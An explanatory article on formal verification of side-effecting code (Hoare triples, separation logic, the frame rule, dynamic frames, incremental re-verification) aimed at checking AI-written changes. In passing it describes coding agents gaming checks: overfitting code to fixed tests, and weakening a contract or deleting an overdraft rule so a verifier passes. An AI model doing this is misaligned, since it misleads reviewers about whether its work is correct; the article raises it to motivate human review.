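# Can formal verification of code with side effects scale to checking changes written by AI?

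## What does it mean to verify code that has side effects?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what it is intended to do. A person writes a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, and a proof shows that the code meets it on every input the specification allows. *Separation Logic* (O'Hearn, 2019) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who argued for the correctness of one program in 1949, and to the general systems that Robert Floyd and C. A. R. Hoare built in the 1960s. For most of the time since, proofs took so much labour that few programs were verified.

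Coding agents, AI systems that write changes to software on instruction, have made verification more urgent. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, agents drafted 110 million pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in September 2026. These made up more than 40% of the month's total, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Individual changes have also grown. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another in 11 days, with about 64 copies of the AI model Claude working at once. The change added just over a million lines. A reviewer can't read that much code closely in 11 days, but still needs to know whether the change does what the task called for and whether it affects anything else.

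### Stating what code must do

Most of the field still builds on a notation from 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, proposed attaching logical conditions to the start and end of a piece of code. In its modern form a Hoare triple looks like this: {P} C {Q}. C is the code, P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. The triple means that if P is true when C starts, Q is true when C finishes. Here is a triple for one line of arithmetic:

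{x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1}

Hoare's rule for assignment works backwards. For a condition to hold of x after the assignment x := x + 1, it must hold of x + 1 before. So x ≥ 1 afterwards requires x + 1 ≥ 1 beforehand, which follows from x ≥ 0. The proof covers every x ≥ 0 without testing individual values.

When C is the body of a function, programmers call its specification a contract. The contract states what the function requires of its caller, what it ensures on return, and which existing data it may modify. Hoare's triple covers the first two. Hoare also saw that contracts are useful in large programs because, once someone has proved a subroutine's contract, the proof of any program that calls the subroutine can use that contract as a lemma.

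Loops need one more idea. Hoare's worked example divides x by y, both whole numbers from zero upwards, by subtracting y over and over:

```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;  q := q + 1
```

To divide x by y, the program sets r to x and q to 0, then repeatedly subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q until r is smaller than y. Dividing 7 by 2 takes r through 7, 5, 3 and 1 and leaves q at 3. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that stays true however many times the loop runs. Here the invariant is x = r + y × q. The starting values satisfy it, and each pass lowers r by y and raises y × q by y, so the sum stays the same. When the loop stops, r is smaller than y, so r is the remainder and q is the quotient.

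If y is 0, subtracting it leaves r unchanged and the loop runs forever. The triple is still true, because it means only that the postcondition holds if the code finishes. Hoare included the proviso "provided that the program successfully terminates". Computer scientists call this partial correctness. It can be a weak guarantee, since a function that always hangs meets every partial-correctness contract. Total correctness adds a proof that the code does finish. The separation logic that later sections rely on, at least in the version O'Hearn presents, also guarantees only partial correctness.

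### What a pass means

Several kinds of tool can return a green tick for the division program, and the ticks differ a good deal in worth.

A passing test means that the program gave the right answer on the inputs someone ran. If nobody tests a division program with a zero divisor, nobody learns that it loops forever. Hoare wrote in 1969 that programmers try a reasonably wide variety of cases and then believe that the program will always work. De Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* distinguishes the confidence that testing gives from the guarantee that a proof gives. De Moura created Lean, one of the leading tools for writing such proofs, and is a partisan in the debate over whether AI-written software needs them. But whatever tool one prefers, a code generator can, as the essay points out, overfit to any fixed set of tests, so that the code passes them without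 being right in general.

A static analyser examines code without running it and looks for certain kinds of bug, usually without a contract. A pass means that it found none of those bugs. An analyser that looks for memory errors would report nothing about the division program, even if the loop added y to r instead of subtracting it, because wrong arithmetic is not a memory error. Users get automation in exchange for these narrower checks. O'Hearn explains that these tools check weaker properties than full correctness so that they can handle bigger codebases and serve more programmers.

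To use a deductive verifier, the programmer writes a contract and usually loop invariants. The tool turns the code and contract into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. If the solver finds a proof, the code meets the contract on every input that the precondition allows. A failure can mean that the code is wrong, an invariant is too weak, or the solver ran out of time. De Moura complains that a pass or fail result from such tools gives an AI little information to guide its search for a proof, and that solver updates often break proofs.

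With a proof assistant, a person or an AI constructs a complete proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. Hoare's proof for the division program, done by hand, illustrates the detail involved. Each of its twelve lines comes with the axiom, lemma or rule that justifies it, and Hoare called the proof "excessively tedious". A pass from a proof assistant can mean the same as a pass from a deductive verifier, since the contract may be identical, but one has to trust a kernel of a few thousand lines instead of a large solver. O'Hearn's examples of systems that people have verified this way are a file system that survives crashes and a commercial operating-system kernel, both done with the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq.

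These ticks differ in soundness. A verifier is sound if it never accepts code that violates the specification. Testing is sound only if it runs every possible input, and a static analyser is sound only if it never misses a bug of the kind it looks for. A sound verifier may still reject correct code because the solver could not find the proof. Soundness is also relative to the specification, so a sound verifier for partial correctness will accept the division program even though the divisor can be zero.

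Every proof also relies on assumptions, which verification researchers call the trusted base. The one-line example already makes one about addition. Computers store integers in a fixed amount of space, so there is a largest one, and Hoare considered what might happen when a program adds 1 to it. If the machine stops without a result, the triple holds because the code never finishes. It also holds if the machine keeps the largest value. But if the machine wraps round to 0, as C's unsigned integers do, x ends at 0 and the triple is false, even though the proof's reasoning is sound, because the machine doesn't add the way the proof assumes.

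A tool can model integer wraparound, and good ones do, but the proof then depends on that model being correct. The trusted base, meaning everything the proof assumes is correct, usually also includes the compiler, the runtime, the hardware, and the verifier's descriptions of unverified libraries. Hoare hoped that people would eventually prove the compiler and the circuits correct too, so that confidence would depend only on the reliability of the electronics, but most projects prove far less than that.

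### Why writing is harder than returning

So far the code has touched only a few named variables. A side effect is anything a function does besides returning a value, such as writing to memory, a file or a database, and Hoare's rules assume that evaluating an expression has none. It is easy to see why they must. Take this triple:

{y = 5} x := f() {y = 5}

Consider the triple {y = 5} x := f() {y = 5}, which means that if y is 5 before the assignment, it is still 5 afterward. The assignment rule proves this immediately, because y = 5 does not mention x. That reasoning is right if f only computes and returns a value. The call then leaves everything the caller already knew true, and the caller only has to learn the returned value. But if f also sets y to 0, the triple is false, and nothing in the line itself shows this. When a function writes to variables, the caller can't rely on any earlier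 fact until someone shows that the writes did not affect it. Hoare wrote that in a language that permits side effects, one would have to prove their absence in each case before using the rules.

Pointers make this worse, and Hoare listed them among the features that "present real difficulty". Most programs keep much of their data in the heap, which is memory allocated while the program runs and reached through pointers or references. Purdue University's lecture slides *Separation Logic* (2026) model the heap as a map from addresses to values. A program's state is then its heap and its local variables, and two new instructions load and store the value at an address.

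Two variables can hold the same address, which is called aliasing. In an example from Northeastern University course notes, a program allocates a memory cell that holds 0, puts its address in X, and copies X into Y. It then writes a new value through Y. Reading through X now returns the new value, although the program never wrote through X.

Aliasing, where two names refer to the same memory cell, can make a specification false even when it looks obviously true. In an example from the University of Pisa, a program stores 1 at address x, 2 at address y and 3 at address z. Afterwards, x holds 1, y holds 2 and z holds 3 only if the three addresses differ. If x and y are the same cell, the 2 overwrites the 1. Without further information, a verifier can conclude only that z holds 3, because that write came last. To prove the rest, it needs a precondition stating that x differs from y, x from z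 and y from z. For n cells, that means n(n − 1)/2 conditions, or 4,950 for a tiny program with a hundred cells.

Shared state is anything that more than one part of a program, or more than one thread, can read or write. The heap is the standard example, but a file path or a database key behaves much like a memory address. Two services that look up the same customer record are in the same position as X and Y above, with the added difficulty that neither service's source code has to mention the other. Threads complicate this further, because another thread may write to shared state between one line of a thread's code and the next.

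### Two parts of a contract

Here is a contract for a function that takes money out of an account, where "old" marks a value from before the call:

```
withdraw(account, amount)
  requires   0 ≤ amount ≤ account.balance
  ensures    account.balance = old(account.balance) − amount
  modifies   account.balance
```

Suppose that an agent, asked to speed this function up, produces a version that still computes the correct balance but also empties the account's transaction history. A verifier that checked only the "requires" and "ensures" lines would accept this version and still be sound, because the code violates neither. The "modifies" line rules it out. Now suppose the agent instead produces a function with an empty body. That version satisfies the "modifies" line, since it changes nothing, but fails the "ensures" line for any withdrawal above zero. A contract therefore needs separate parts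 to specify what the code must do and what it must leave unchanged.

Reading a change by eye works better for checking that it does what it is meant to do than for checking that it leaves everything else alone. A reviewer sees the lines that differ, but those lines don't show every other place in the program that holds a reference to the same memory. Pull requests that agents start on GitHub are also more likely to alter several files, at about 87% compared with 79% for the others (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). In a survey of engineers and their managers, only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey, so the figure deserves some caution.

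The Bun rewrite is a real example of code losing a side effect. The old code called a function that added a file to a list the development server uses for reloading pages. That call was inside an assertion, a built-in check that a condition holds. In the old language, the assertion's contents run in every build of the program. In the new one, Claude chose a kind of assertion that is left out of release builds, the ones users get, so the call was left out too. Page reloading then broke for some projects in release builds, though it worked in debug builds.

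The two lines look almost identical. Two more copies of Claude had reviewed every line of the port, and Bun's whole test suite, with more than a million checks, had passed on every platform. Sumner, who works for Claude's maker Anthropic, counts 19 known regressions from the rewrite, all since fixed. That is not many for a million lines, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Still, if the surrounding code had a contract ensuring that "the file is now on the list", a verifier using the release build's rules would have rejected the code, while one using the debug build's rules would have accepted it.

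The "modifies" line in the example is short because it names only what may change. Everything else, including the other accounts, the transaction history, and the rest of the heap, must stay the same. This unchanged part is called the frame. No one can list it cell by cell, and separation logic's frame rule means the verifier doesn't have to.

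## How can a proof about one piece of code ignore the rest of memory?

Consider a function that moves money between two accounts. The variables a and b hold addresses, and [a] means the contents of the memory cell at address a:

```
transfer(a, b, n)
    s := [a]
    t := [b]
    [a] := s − n
    [b] := t + n
```

If account a holds 100 and account b holds 50, transfer(a, b, 30) leaves 70 in a and 80 in b. But if a and b are the same account, holding 100, then the balances the function reads, s and t, are both 100. The function writes 70 to the account and then overwrites it with 130, so the customer gains 30 that no other account has lost.

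A proof about transfer has to handle this aliased call. It also has to handle all the other accounts in the bank, which the code never mentions.

### The frame problem

A natural contract for transfer ensures that a's balance falls by n and b's rises by n. Suppose a caller also uses a third account, c, which holds 200 and must still hold 200 after the call. The code for transfer clearly leaves c unchanged, provided that c is neither a nor b. But modular verification checks the caller using only transfer's contract, which doesn't yet have anything like the "modifies" line in the withdraw contract.

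The caller needs an upper bound on the locations that transfer may modify. The University of Lisbon lecture slides *Software Specification* call the task of supplying that bound the frame problem.

The name comes from artificial intelligence, where researchers wanted to describe the effect of an action without listing everything it leaves unchanged. Such a list is also impractical for a program because, according to Purdue's slides, the proof then grows with the size of the heap rather than the size of the command.

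### Why the older rule fails

For programs without pointers, Hoare logic has a cheap solution called the rule of constancy. The symbol ∧ means "and":

```
from    {P} C {Q}
infer   {P ∧ R} C {Q ∧ R}     if C assigns to no variable in R
```

If the three balances were ordinary variables, this rule would be enough. The code would assign to a and b, and the fact c = 200 mentions neither, so it would still be true at the end. Applying the rule only requires looking at the names on the left of each assignment. John Reynolds, a founder of separation logic, wrote in the 2002 survey *Separation Logic* that people had long understood this rule to be vital for scalability. It lets someone prove a short specification about the variables a command uses and add facts about other variables later.

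When a program uses pointers, checking which variables a command assigns to is not enough. The command [a] := 70 changes a cell in the heap but assigns to no variable, since a still holds the same address afterwards. The rule's condition is therefore met for any R, including "the cell at c holds 200". The rule then lets us conclude that the cell at c still holds 200, which is false if c and a are the same address. Reynolds gives a similar counterexample, in which a program writes 4 through x and the rule lets us conclude that y still points to 3, even when x = y.

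The same fault breaks the proof of transfer itself. After the function writes to a, the proof requires b's cell to be unchanged, which is true only if the accounts differ. Adding a ≠ b to the precondition would fix this step, but this approach again requires a separate condition for every pair of cells.

### Describing memory in separate pieces

Separation logic builds the distinctness of cells into its notation. Its basic assertion, a ↦ 100 (pronounced "a points to 100"), is true of a heap that consists of exactly one cell, at address a, containing 100. Because the heap has exactly one cell, the assertion describes a piece of memory rather than all of it. The assertion a ↦ − means that the cell exists but could contain anything.

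The separating conjunction, written *, joins descriptions of different pieces:

```
a heap h satisfies P * Q if h splits into two parts, h₀ and h₁,
with no address in common, where h₀ satisfies P and h₁ satisfies Q
```

a ↦ 100 * b ↦ 50 describes a heap of two cells. No address can be in both parts, so a and b must differ. For the same reason, a ↦ 100 * a ↦ 100 is false of every heap. With ordinary "and", a ↦ 100 ∧ b ↦ 100 requires one single-cell heap to fit both descriptions, so it is true only when a and b are the same address. The * operator splits only the heap, and both parts use the same variables.

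Two rules that hold for ordinary "and" fail for *. Normally, P implies "P and P", and "P and Q" implies P. But a ↦ 100 does not imply a ↦ 100 * a ↦ 100, because that would require a second cell. Similarly, a ↦ 100 * b ↦ 50 does not imply a ↦ 100, because that would leave out b's cell. A proof has to account for every cell it starts with, so verifiers based on this logic can also detect memory leaks.

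For a hundred distinct cells, 99 stars replace the 4,950 inequalities. The saving is greater still with linked data. Reynolds begins the survey with a short loop that reverses a linked list in place, where i points to the part still to be reversed and j to the part already done. The loop goes wrong if the two parts share a cell. Without *, the invariant needs a separate definition of which cells a program can reach from which, and a clause stating that nothing except the end marker is reachable from both i and j. If the program also has an unrelated list x that must survive, the invariant needs another clause comparing x with both. With *, the part about memory is just this, where the Greek letters stand for the lists' contents:

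```
list α i  *  list β j  *  list γ x
```

### The frame rule

Even this mentions x, which the loop never touches. The frame rule, which O'Hearn proposed and named in homage to the frame problem, removes the need to mention it:

```
from    {P} C {Q}
infer   {P * R} C {Q * R}     if C assigns to no variable in R
```

The frame rule is the rule of constancy with * in place of ∧. The assertion R, called the frame, can describe one cell or the entire rest of memory.

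The rule works only because {P} C {Q} has a stronger meaning in separation logic than in Hoare's original logic. If C starts on a heap that satisfies P, the triple guarantees that Q holds if C finishes, and also that C never reads, writes or frees a cell outside that heap, except for cells C allocates itself. Accessing any other address counts as a memory fault, and the triple is false if any run of C from such a heap can fault.

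This meaning of the triple explains why the rule holds. Suppose a heap satisfies P * R, so it splits into a part h₀ satisfying P and a part h₁ satisfying R. The triple guarantees that C can run on h₀ alone without a fault, so every existing cell C uses is in h₀, and adding h₁ doesn't change what C does. New cells come from unused addresses, so they can't overlap h₁. When C finishes, h₁ is unchanged and still satisfies R. The rule still needs its condition on variables because R might mention a variable that C assigns to, and splitting the heap doesn't protect variables.

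Hongseok Yang, who developed the logic with O'Hearn and Reynolds, proved that the frame rule is also complete in a certain sense. If all we know about a command C is that {P} C {Q} is valid, then the frame rule and three standard rules of Hoare logic are enough to derive every other triple that follows from that fact.

### Proving the transfer

The proof of transfer needs an axiom for writing to a cell and another for reading from one:

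```
write:   {a ↦ −}  [a] := v  {a ↦ v}
read:    {a ↦ v}  s := [a]  {s = v ∧ a ↦ v}
```

Each of these "small axioms" mentions a single cell. O'Hearn writes that they can shock people at first because they look too simple. Earlier methods had to describe how a write might affect properties of a whole linked structure. The small axioms don't have to, because the frame rule supplies everything else.

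In the proof below, each line in braces is true at that point in the program:

```
{a ↦ 100 * b ↦ 50}
    s := [a]
{s = 100 ∧ (a ↦ 100 * b ↦ 50)}
    t := [b]
{s = 100 ∧ t = 50 ∧ (a ↦ 100 * b ↦ 50)}
    [a] := s − 30
{s = 100 ∧ t = 50 ∧ (a ↦ 70 * b ↦ 50)}
    [b] := t + 30
{a ↦ 70 * b ↦ 80}
```

For the line [a] := s − 30, the write axiom gives {a ↦ −} [a] := s − 30 {a ↦ s − 30}. The frame is b ↦ 50, together with the facts that s is 100 and t is 50. The command assigns to no variable, so the frame rule carries the whole frame over unchanged. Since s is 100, the cell at a now holds 70. The rule of constancy failed at this step, but the frame rule succeeds because the * between the two accounts guarantees that a write to a can't reach b. When the program writes to b, the frame is a ↦ 70, and the argument is the same.

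The third account now costs one line. Choosing c ↦ 200 as R gives:

```
{a ↦ 100 * b ↦ 50 * c ↦ 200}
    transfer(a, b, 30)
{a ↦ 70 * b ↦ 80 * c ↦ 200}
```

This step doesn't require anyone to look inside transfer again, and it would be just as short if R described a million accounts and the bank's mailing list. O'Hearn's principle of local reasoning, which the 2019 article quotes, is that a proof should only have to deal with the cells a program actually accesses: "The value of any other cell will automatically remain unchanged."

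The frame can also change from one call to the next. If the caller then runs transfer(b, c, 10), b and c become the footprint (the cells the code uses) and a ↦ 70 becomes the frame. The balances end at 70, 70 and 210. O'Hearn applies the same idea to a recursive function that deletes a binary tree. Its contract is {tree(r)} deletetree(r) {emp}, where emp means an empty heap. The function deletes the left subtree while the root and right subtree are in the frame, then deletes the right subtree with only the root in the frame, and finally frees the root. Without the frame rule, the contract would need extra clauses, unrelated to deleting a tree, about what each call leaves unchanged.

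### When both accounts are the same

A verifier rejects the call that created money, transfer(a, a, 30), because the caller would have to establish the precondition a ↦ 100 * a ↦ 100, which no heap satisfies. If the two account numbers come from a web form, the program has to test that they differ before it calls transfer. Rust's ownership rules let the compiler reject a similar call, one that passes two mutable references to the same account, even without a contract.

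The function's code has not changed, and it would still create money if someone ran it from unverified code. Separation logic can even prove that it does:

```
{a ↦ 100}  transfer(a, a, 30)  {a ↦ 130}
```

This statement is true, but the function it describes is bad. A bank that allowed transfers from an account to itself would require a ↦ 100 at the end, and the proof would fail. Moving the line t := [b] below the write to a fixes the code, because the function then reads 70 and writes back 100. The new version meets both the contract for two different accounts and the contract for the same account passed twice.

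Some programs share memory on purpose, and for them * can be too strict. Reynolds discusses a function that copies a tree. The function also works when two branches of the original share a subtree, but the proof for ordinary trees does not. While the function copies the left branch, the right branch can't serve as the frame, because the two overlap. A contract ensuring only that the structure passed in still represents the same tree is too weak, because a call on the left branch could rearrange the shared cells in a way that preserves the left branch's tree but changes the right's. Reynolds solves this with a contract containing a placeholder p that can stand for any assertion, so that whatever was true of the existing cells before the copy must be true of them afterwards. This makes the proof work, but someone has to recognize that the stronger contract is needed.

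### A patch that also writes to a counter

Now suppose that a coding agent, asked to tidy up transfer, adds two lines to collect usage statistics. The variable count holds the address of a counter that other parts of the program also use:

```
    [b] := t + n
    u := [count]
    [count] := u + 1
```

The balances are still correct, and any test that checks only the balances will pass. The proof runs as before until it reaches a ↦ 70 * b ↦ 80. The next command reads the cell at count, and the read axiom requires count ↦ v for some value v. The proof stops there because nothing in it provides that cell.

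The triple is now false, so a better solver would not help. On a heap that contains only the two accounts, reading count is a memory fault. If a verifier accepted the patch anyway, a caller whose counter was 7 could use count ↦ 7 as the frame and "prove" that the counter was still 7 after the call, when it would be 8. A patch that only read the counter would also fail, because reading a cell requires the precondition to include it.

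The agent can remove the two lines or change the contract:

```
{a ↦ 100 * b ↦ 50 * count ↦ k}
    transfer(a, b, 30)
{a ↦ 70 * b ↦ 80 * count ↦ k + 1}
```

The revised contract is accurate, and a reviewer can see the new side effect in it without reading the body. But every caller must now include the counter in its own precondition, and so must every caller of those callers. O'Hearn, Yang and Reynolds (2009) warned that if contracts had to describe the internal data of every module a function might use, a change inside one module would force changes to the contracts of all the functions that used it, leaving no hope of scaling. For a statistics counter that no code depends on for correctness, the complaint about engineering effort seems fair to me, and the usual response is to hide the counter inside a module.

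An agent allowed to edit contracts could also weaken one without adding a visible side effect. It might widen the precondition to cover c and have the postcondition state only that c's cell still exists, c ↦ −. The contract would be valid, but a caller could no longer conclude that c holds 200, because c has moved from the frame into the footprint. In Reynolds's terms, every valid specification is "tight", meaning it covers all the existing cells the code uses, but it need not be "local", meaning it covers no others. The frame rule protects only the memory that the precondition leaves out, so a reviewer should be suspicious of a precondition that has grown.

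### Other ways to state a frame

Many verifiers don't use separation logic, and their users write the frame down explicitly. In C, with the specification language ACSL, a contract for transfer could look like this, leaving aside integer overflow:

```
requires \valid(a) && \valid(b) && a != b;
assigns  *a, *b;
ensures  *a == \old(*a) - n && *b == \old(*b) + n;
```

*VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar contract for swap, a function that swaps two elements of an array. The contract requires both positions to be valid memory, ensures that their values change places, and has an "assigns" line that lists only those two positions. This line serves the same purpose as the "modifies" line in the earlier withdraw contract. Once the verifier has proved that swap meets its contract, it can use the contract to check a function that reverses a whole array by repeated swaps, without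 inspecting the body of swap again.

Whoever writes such a contract has to list the locations that may change and consider aliasing separately. If the contract for transfer omits a != b, the verifier rejects the body, since the postcondition is false when the accounts are the same. In separation logic, the * already implies a ≠ b, so an error appears only where a caller passes the same account twice. This default can rule out harmless cases, such as swapping an element with itself. The contract that Lin and colleagues give allows that swap, but Purdue's slides prove a swap of two memory cells from the precondition x ↦ v₁ * y ↦ v₂, which excludes it.

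An "assigns" list also means there is more to prove about each caller. To conclude that c still holds 200 after the call, the verifier must establish that c is equal to neither a nor b. An automatic solver can often do this unaided, but it needs facts that imply these inequalities, and in a program with many pointers the caller's contract may have to state them.

A fixed list of locations is also awkward for data that grows. A contract can name a range of positions in an array, but a transaction history stored as a linked list has no such range, and it occupies different cells after every transaction. *Dynamic Frames* (Kassios, 2006) introduced specifications in which the frame is a value that can change as the program runs. The history would carry the set of locations it currently occupies, and the contract for adding an entry would permit changes to those locations. Kassios wanted to allow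 sharing and still let a module hide its internals. A caller can rely on two sets being disjoint without knowing which locations are in them.

*An Automatic Verifier for Java-Like Programs Based on Dynamic Frames* adds a footprint to each method's contract, which is an upper bound on the locations the method reads or writes. The footprint includes reads because contracts in this system can call methods that have no side effects, such as one that returns an account's balance. After a write, the verifier must determine whether such a method would still return the same result, which it would if the write falls outside the method's footprint.

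Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, also uses dynamic frames. Its users write "modifies" clauses for methods and "reads" clauses for functions that depend on the heap. For linked structures, they usually maintain the set of locations by hand, using extra code that exists only for the verifier, and state which sets are disjoint. The clause "modifies a" permits changes to every field of the object a. To stop a patch from emptying the account's history, a contract for withdraw would therefore need to name the balance field or ensure that the history is unchanged.

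Implicit dynamic frames, which Jan Smans and others developed, spare the author the separate frame clause. The contract instead states which locations the function has permission to access, and the verifier infers the frame from that. In Viper, a verifier that uses this method, transfer's contract would be:

```
requires acc(a.balance) && acc(b.balance)
ensures  acc(a.balance) && acc(b.balance)
ensures  a.balance == old(a.balance) - n
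ensures  b.balance == old(b.balance) + n
```

Here acc(a.balance) means full permission to read and write a's balance. Each location has only one full permission, so requiring both acc(a.balance) and acc(b.balance) implies that a and b differ, just as * does. A caller hands over the permissions for a and b and gets them back on return. It keeps the permission for c throughout, so c still holds 200 after the call. The counter patch fails verification because transfer has no permission for the counter. Nagini applies the same approach to Python by translating programs and their contracts into Viper's language.

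According to *The Relationship Between Separation Logic and Implicit Dynamic Frames*, implicit dynamic frames were designed to provide the benefits of separation logic while using existing tools for first-order logic. Separation logic describes partial heaps, so each assertion covers only its own piece of memory. Implicit dynamic frames use one complete heap and a separate record of permissions. A contract can therefore contain an expression such as a.balance directly, whereas standard separation logic has to name the stored value through ↦. Programmers probably find the direct expression easier to read. Whoever writes the contract still has to request every permission, including those for locations that the function only reads.

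VeriFast, a verifier for C, Java and Rust, writes separation logic's ↦ as |-> and * as &\*&. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that adds a node to the end of a linked list. The contract is two short lines, which require an acyclic list and ensure that the function returns one. The rest of the proof needs 34 lines of auxiliary specification for 16 lines of code. Some of these lines define what a list is. Others mark where VeriFast should unfold that definition to expose a node and where it should fold it up again. The loop invariant divides the list into the nodes already passed, the current node and the nodes still to come. A lemma proves that two adjoining stretches of list make one longer stretch, because VeriFast can't work that out by itself. Across the 60 programs in the study, the verified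 versions average 81 lines of specification for 43 lines of code. Tools that use bi-abduction can infer some missing specifications, but in VeriFast the person or AI doing the proof has to write most of them.

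## How much must be checked again when one function changes?

Suppose a banking program has 1,000 verified functions, each with a contract. Twelve of them call transfer directly, and another 288 call it indirectly through those twelve. If a coding agent edits transfer, repeating all 1,000 proofs would be safe but slow. The verifier can usually repeat far fewer, and the number depends mainly on whether the edit changes transfer's contract.

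### Replacing a call with its contract

In modular verification, once the verifier has proved a function's body, the contract stands in for the function everywhere else. Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, spell out what this means at a call. The verifier checks the precondition, discards what it knew about the locations that the contract allows the function to modify, and assumes the postcondition. For a function pay_rent that moves 900 from a tenant to a landlord, the steps are:

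```
call      transfer(tenant, landlord, 900)
check     tenant ≠ landlord
forget    both balances
assume    tenant's balance   = its old value − 900
          landlord's balance = its old value + 900
```

Suppose the agent changes only the body of transfer, moving the line t := [b] below the write to a. With this edit, a transfer from an account to itself no longer creates money. The contract still requires a ≠ b, so the write to a can't affect b's cell, t still receives b's old balance, and the postcondition holds. The verifier has to repeat only the proof of transfer, because the other 999 proofs didn't use its body and remain valid.

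Next, suppose the agent bans overdrafts by adding n ≤ a's balance to the precondition. The verifier must now prove that all twelve direct callers meet this condition. Say that nine of them already test the balance before paying, so their proofs go through. Two more need an extra "if", but their callers need no new proofs as long as the two functions' contracts allow for a payment that doesn't happen. The last one, pay_rent, has no sensible way to handle a tenant who can't pay, so the agent adds "the tenant has at least 900" to pay_rent's own precondition. The verifier must then check the five callers of pay_rent. If they all meet the new condition, the edit requires 18 proofs: one for transfer, twelve for its direct callers and five for the callers of pay_rent. If every function passed the condition up to its callers, the edit would require 301.

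Weakening the postcondition has a similar effect. The agent could leave the precondition alone and make transfer do nothing when the account has too little money. The postcondition must then allow either that the money moves or that neither balance changes. If another function ships an order after calling transfer, the verifier can no longer prove that the customer has paid, so that function's proof correctly fails even though its code hasn't changed.

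| Edit to transfer | Proofs at stake |
|---|---|
| New body, same contract | transfer |
| Weaker precondition or stronger postcondition | transfer |
| Stronger precondition or weaker postcondition | transfer and its 12 direct callers, then perhaps their callers |
| More locations that transfer may modify | transfer and its 12 direct callers, then usually their callers |

Real tools are a little cruder than this. *The Dafny Integrated Development Environment* (Leino and Wüstholz, 2014) describes how Dafny decides which proofs to repeat. Dafny computes separate checksums for a method and its specification, and it reuses a stored result only if the checksums of everything the proof depends on are unchanged. Editing a comment changes no checksum, but strengthening a postcondition changes the specification's checksum, so Dafny repeats the callers' proofs even though they are bound to remain valid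 in principle.

Some functions also appear inside contracts, and editing such a function can require a lot of rechecking. If 400 contracts in the bank use a function valid_account, a one-line change to its definition changes the meaning of all 400. In a small example from Leino and Wüstholz, changing one such function from "true" to "false" makes Dafny verify the whole program again.

*Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia and colleagues, 2012) followed 21 projects that used contracts through about 7,700 revisions and found that function bodies changed far more often than their contracts. When contracts did change, programmers added conditions slightly more often than they removed them. This is encouraging, but most of these contracts did little more than rule out null references, and almost any edit will still satisfy a contract that loose. Contracts that specify full behaviour probably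 change more often.

### Which contract should give way

A failed check at a call shows that two contracts conflict, but not which one is wrong. Lin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of conflict, using a program in which `main` calls `reverse` to reverse an array and `reverse` calls `swap`.

The callee's postcondition may be too weak. If the proof of main must show that 1, 2, 3 has become 3, 2, 1, and the contract of reverse ensures nothing, main can't be verified until reverse has a stronger postcondition. Proving that postcondition may in turn require a stronger one for swap, so the repair proceeds from caller to callee.

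The callee's precondition may be too strong. Suppose `swap` unnecessarily requires i ≥ j. The loop in `reverse` passes a position from the front half of the array as i and one from the back half as j, so the precondition check fails. To fix this, someone must delete the condition from `swap` and prove its body without it, so a failed check in the caller again requires a new proof further down the call graph.

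Finally, the caller's own precondition may be too weak. If swap rightly requires valid memory but reverse requires only that the array's length is not negative, then reverse must require a valid array too. That change affects main, which calls reverse and must now supply a valid array.

When a caller needs a stronger postcondition from a function, the function may need a stronger precondition to prove it, which affects callers that had no problem before. Lin and colleagues point out that tools that work strictly from callees to callers can't change a callee's contract when a caller needs it, because they have already finalized that contract. Their system, VERDICT, gives each function its own AI agent, which can request changes from callees and report changes to callers.

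Verification doesn't show which repair is right. Deleting i ≥ j from swap's contract is harmless. An agent that deleted n ≤ a's balance from transfer's contract would also get a pass if the code can store negative balances, but the bank would lose its overdraft rule. Someone who knows what the bank wants has to tell the two edits apart, which is a good reason for a person to review any edit that weakens a contract, even if nobody reads the new function body.

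### Why one edit can cost more than one proof

The bank example above is unrealistic in that every function has a contract. Estler and colleagues had to search for projects that used contracts, and they note that the overwhelming majority of software has no formal specification. Suppose transfer calls an old function, log_event, that has no contract. Charalambous and colleagues explain that without a list of what log_event may modify, the verifier has to assume that the call changed every location it could reach. If those locations include the two balances, the proof of transfer fails.

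A contract for log_event must be proved, and log_event may call fifty other functions without contracts. Charalambous and colleagues stop at a chosen call depth. For functions at shallower depths, an AI model proposes proper contracts and a verifier checks them. Functions at the chosen depth get a deliberately weak contract with no precondition, no useful postcondition, and permission to change everything the function can reach. This weak contract is sound and needs no proof, but it can give the verifier too little information to prove anything about the caller. Going one level deeper recovers some precision but requires more contracts.

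New side effects take a lot of work to check even in a fully specified program, because they spread into callers' contracts, as the usage counter in transfer did. A caller can use an "if" to stop a stronger precondition from spreading, but it can hide a write only by restoring the old value. In the worst case, the two-line patch alters the contracts of transfer and all 300 functions above it. Nobody seems to have measured how far such edits spread in real code. Contracts that name a module's private data as one set, as Kassios proposed, avoid most of the rewriting, but they don't show readers that the counter exists.

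A deductive verifier sends queries to a solver, and each query contains the goal along with background facts about the language and about other functions. Deciding such queries is impossible in general, so solvers rely on heuristics. A harmless edit can change how the heuristics search and make the proof fail or run out of time, even though the code is still correct. Researchers call this proof instability.

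Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, measured solver instability on 17,043 queries from six verified systems, including a security hypervisor and a key-value store. They renamed symbols, shuffled the order of the facts and changed the solver's random seed, none of which alters a query's meaning. For each kind of change, they ran 60 variants with a limit of 60 seconds each. They called a query unstable if, roughly, the solver proved more than 5% but fewer than 95% of its variants. With the newest version of the solver Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable overall, and 5.0% in the worst project.

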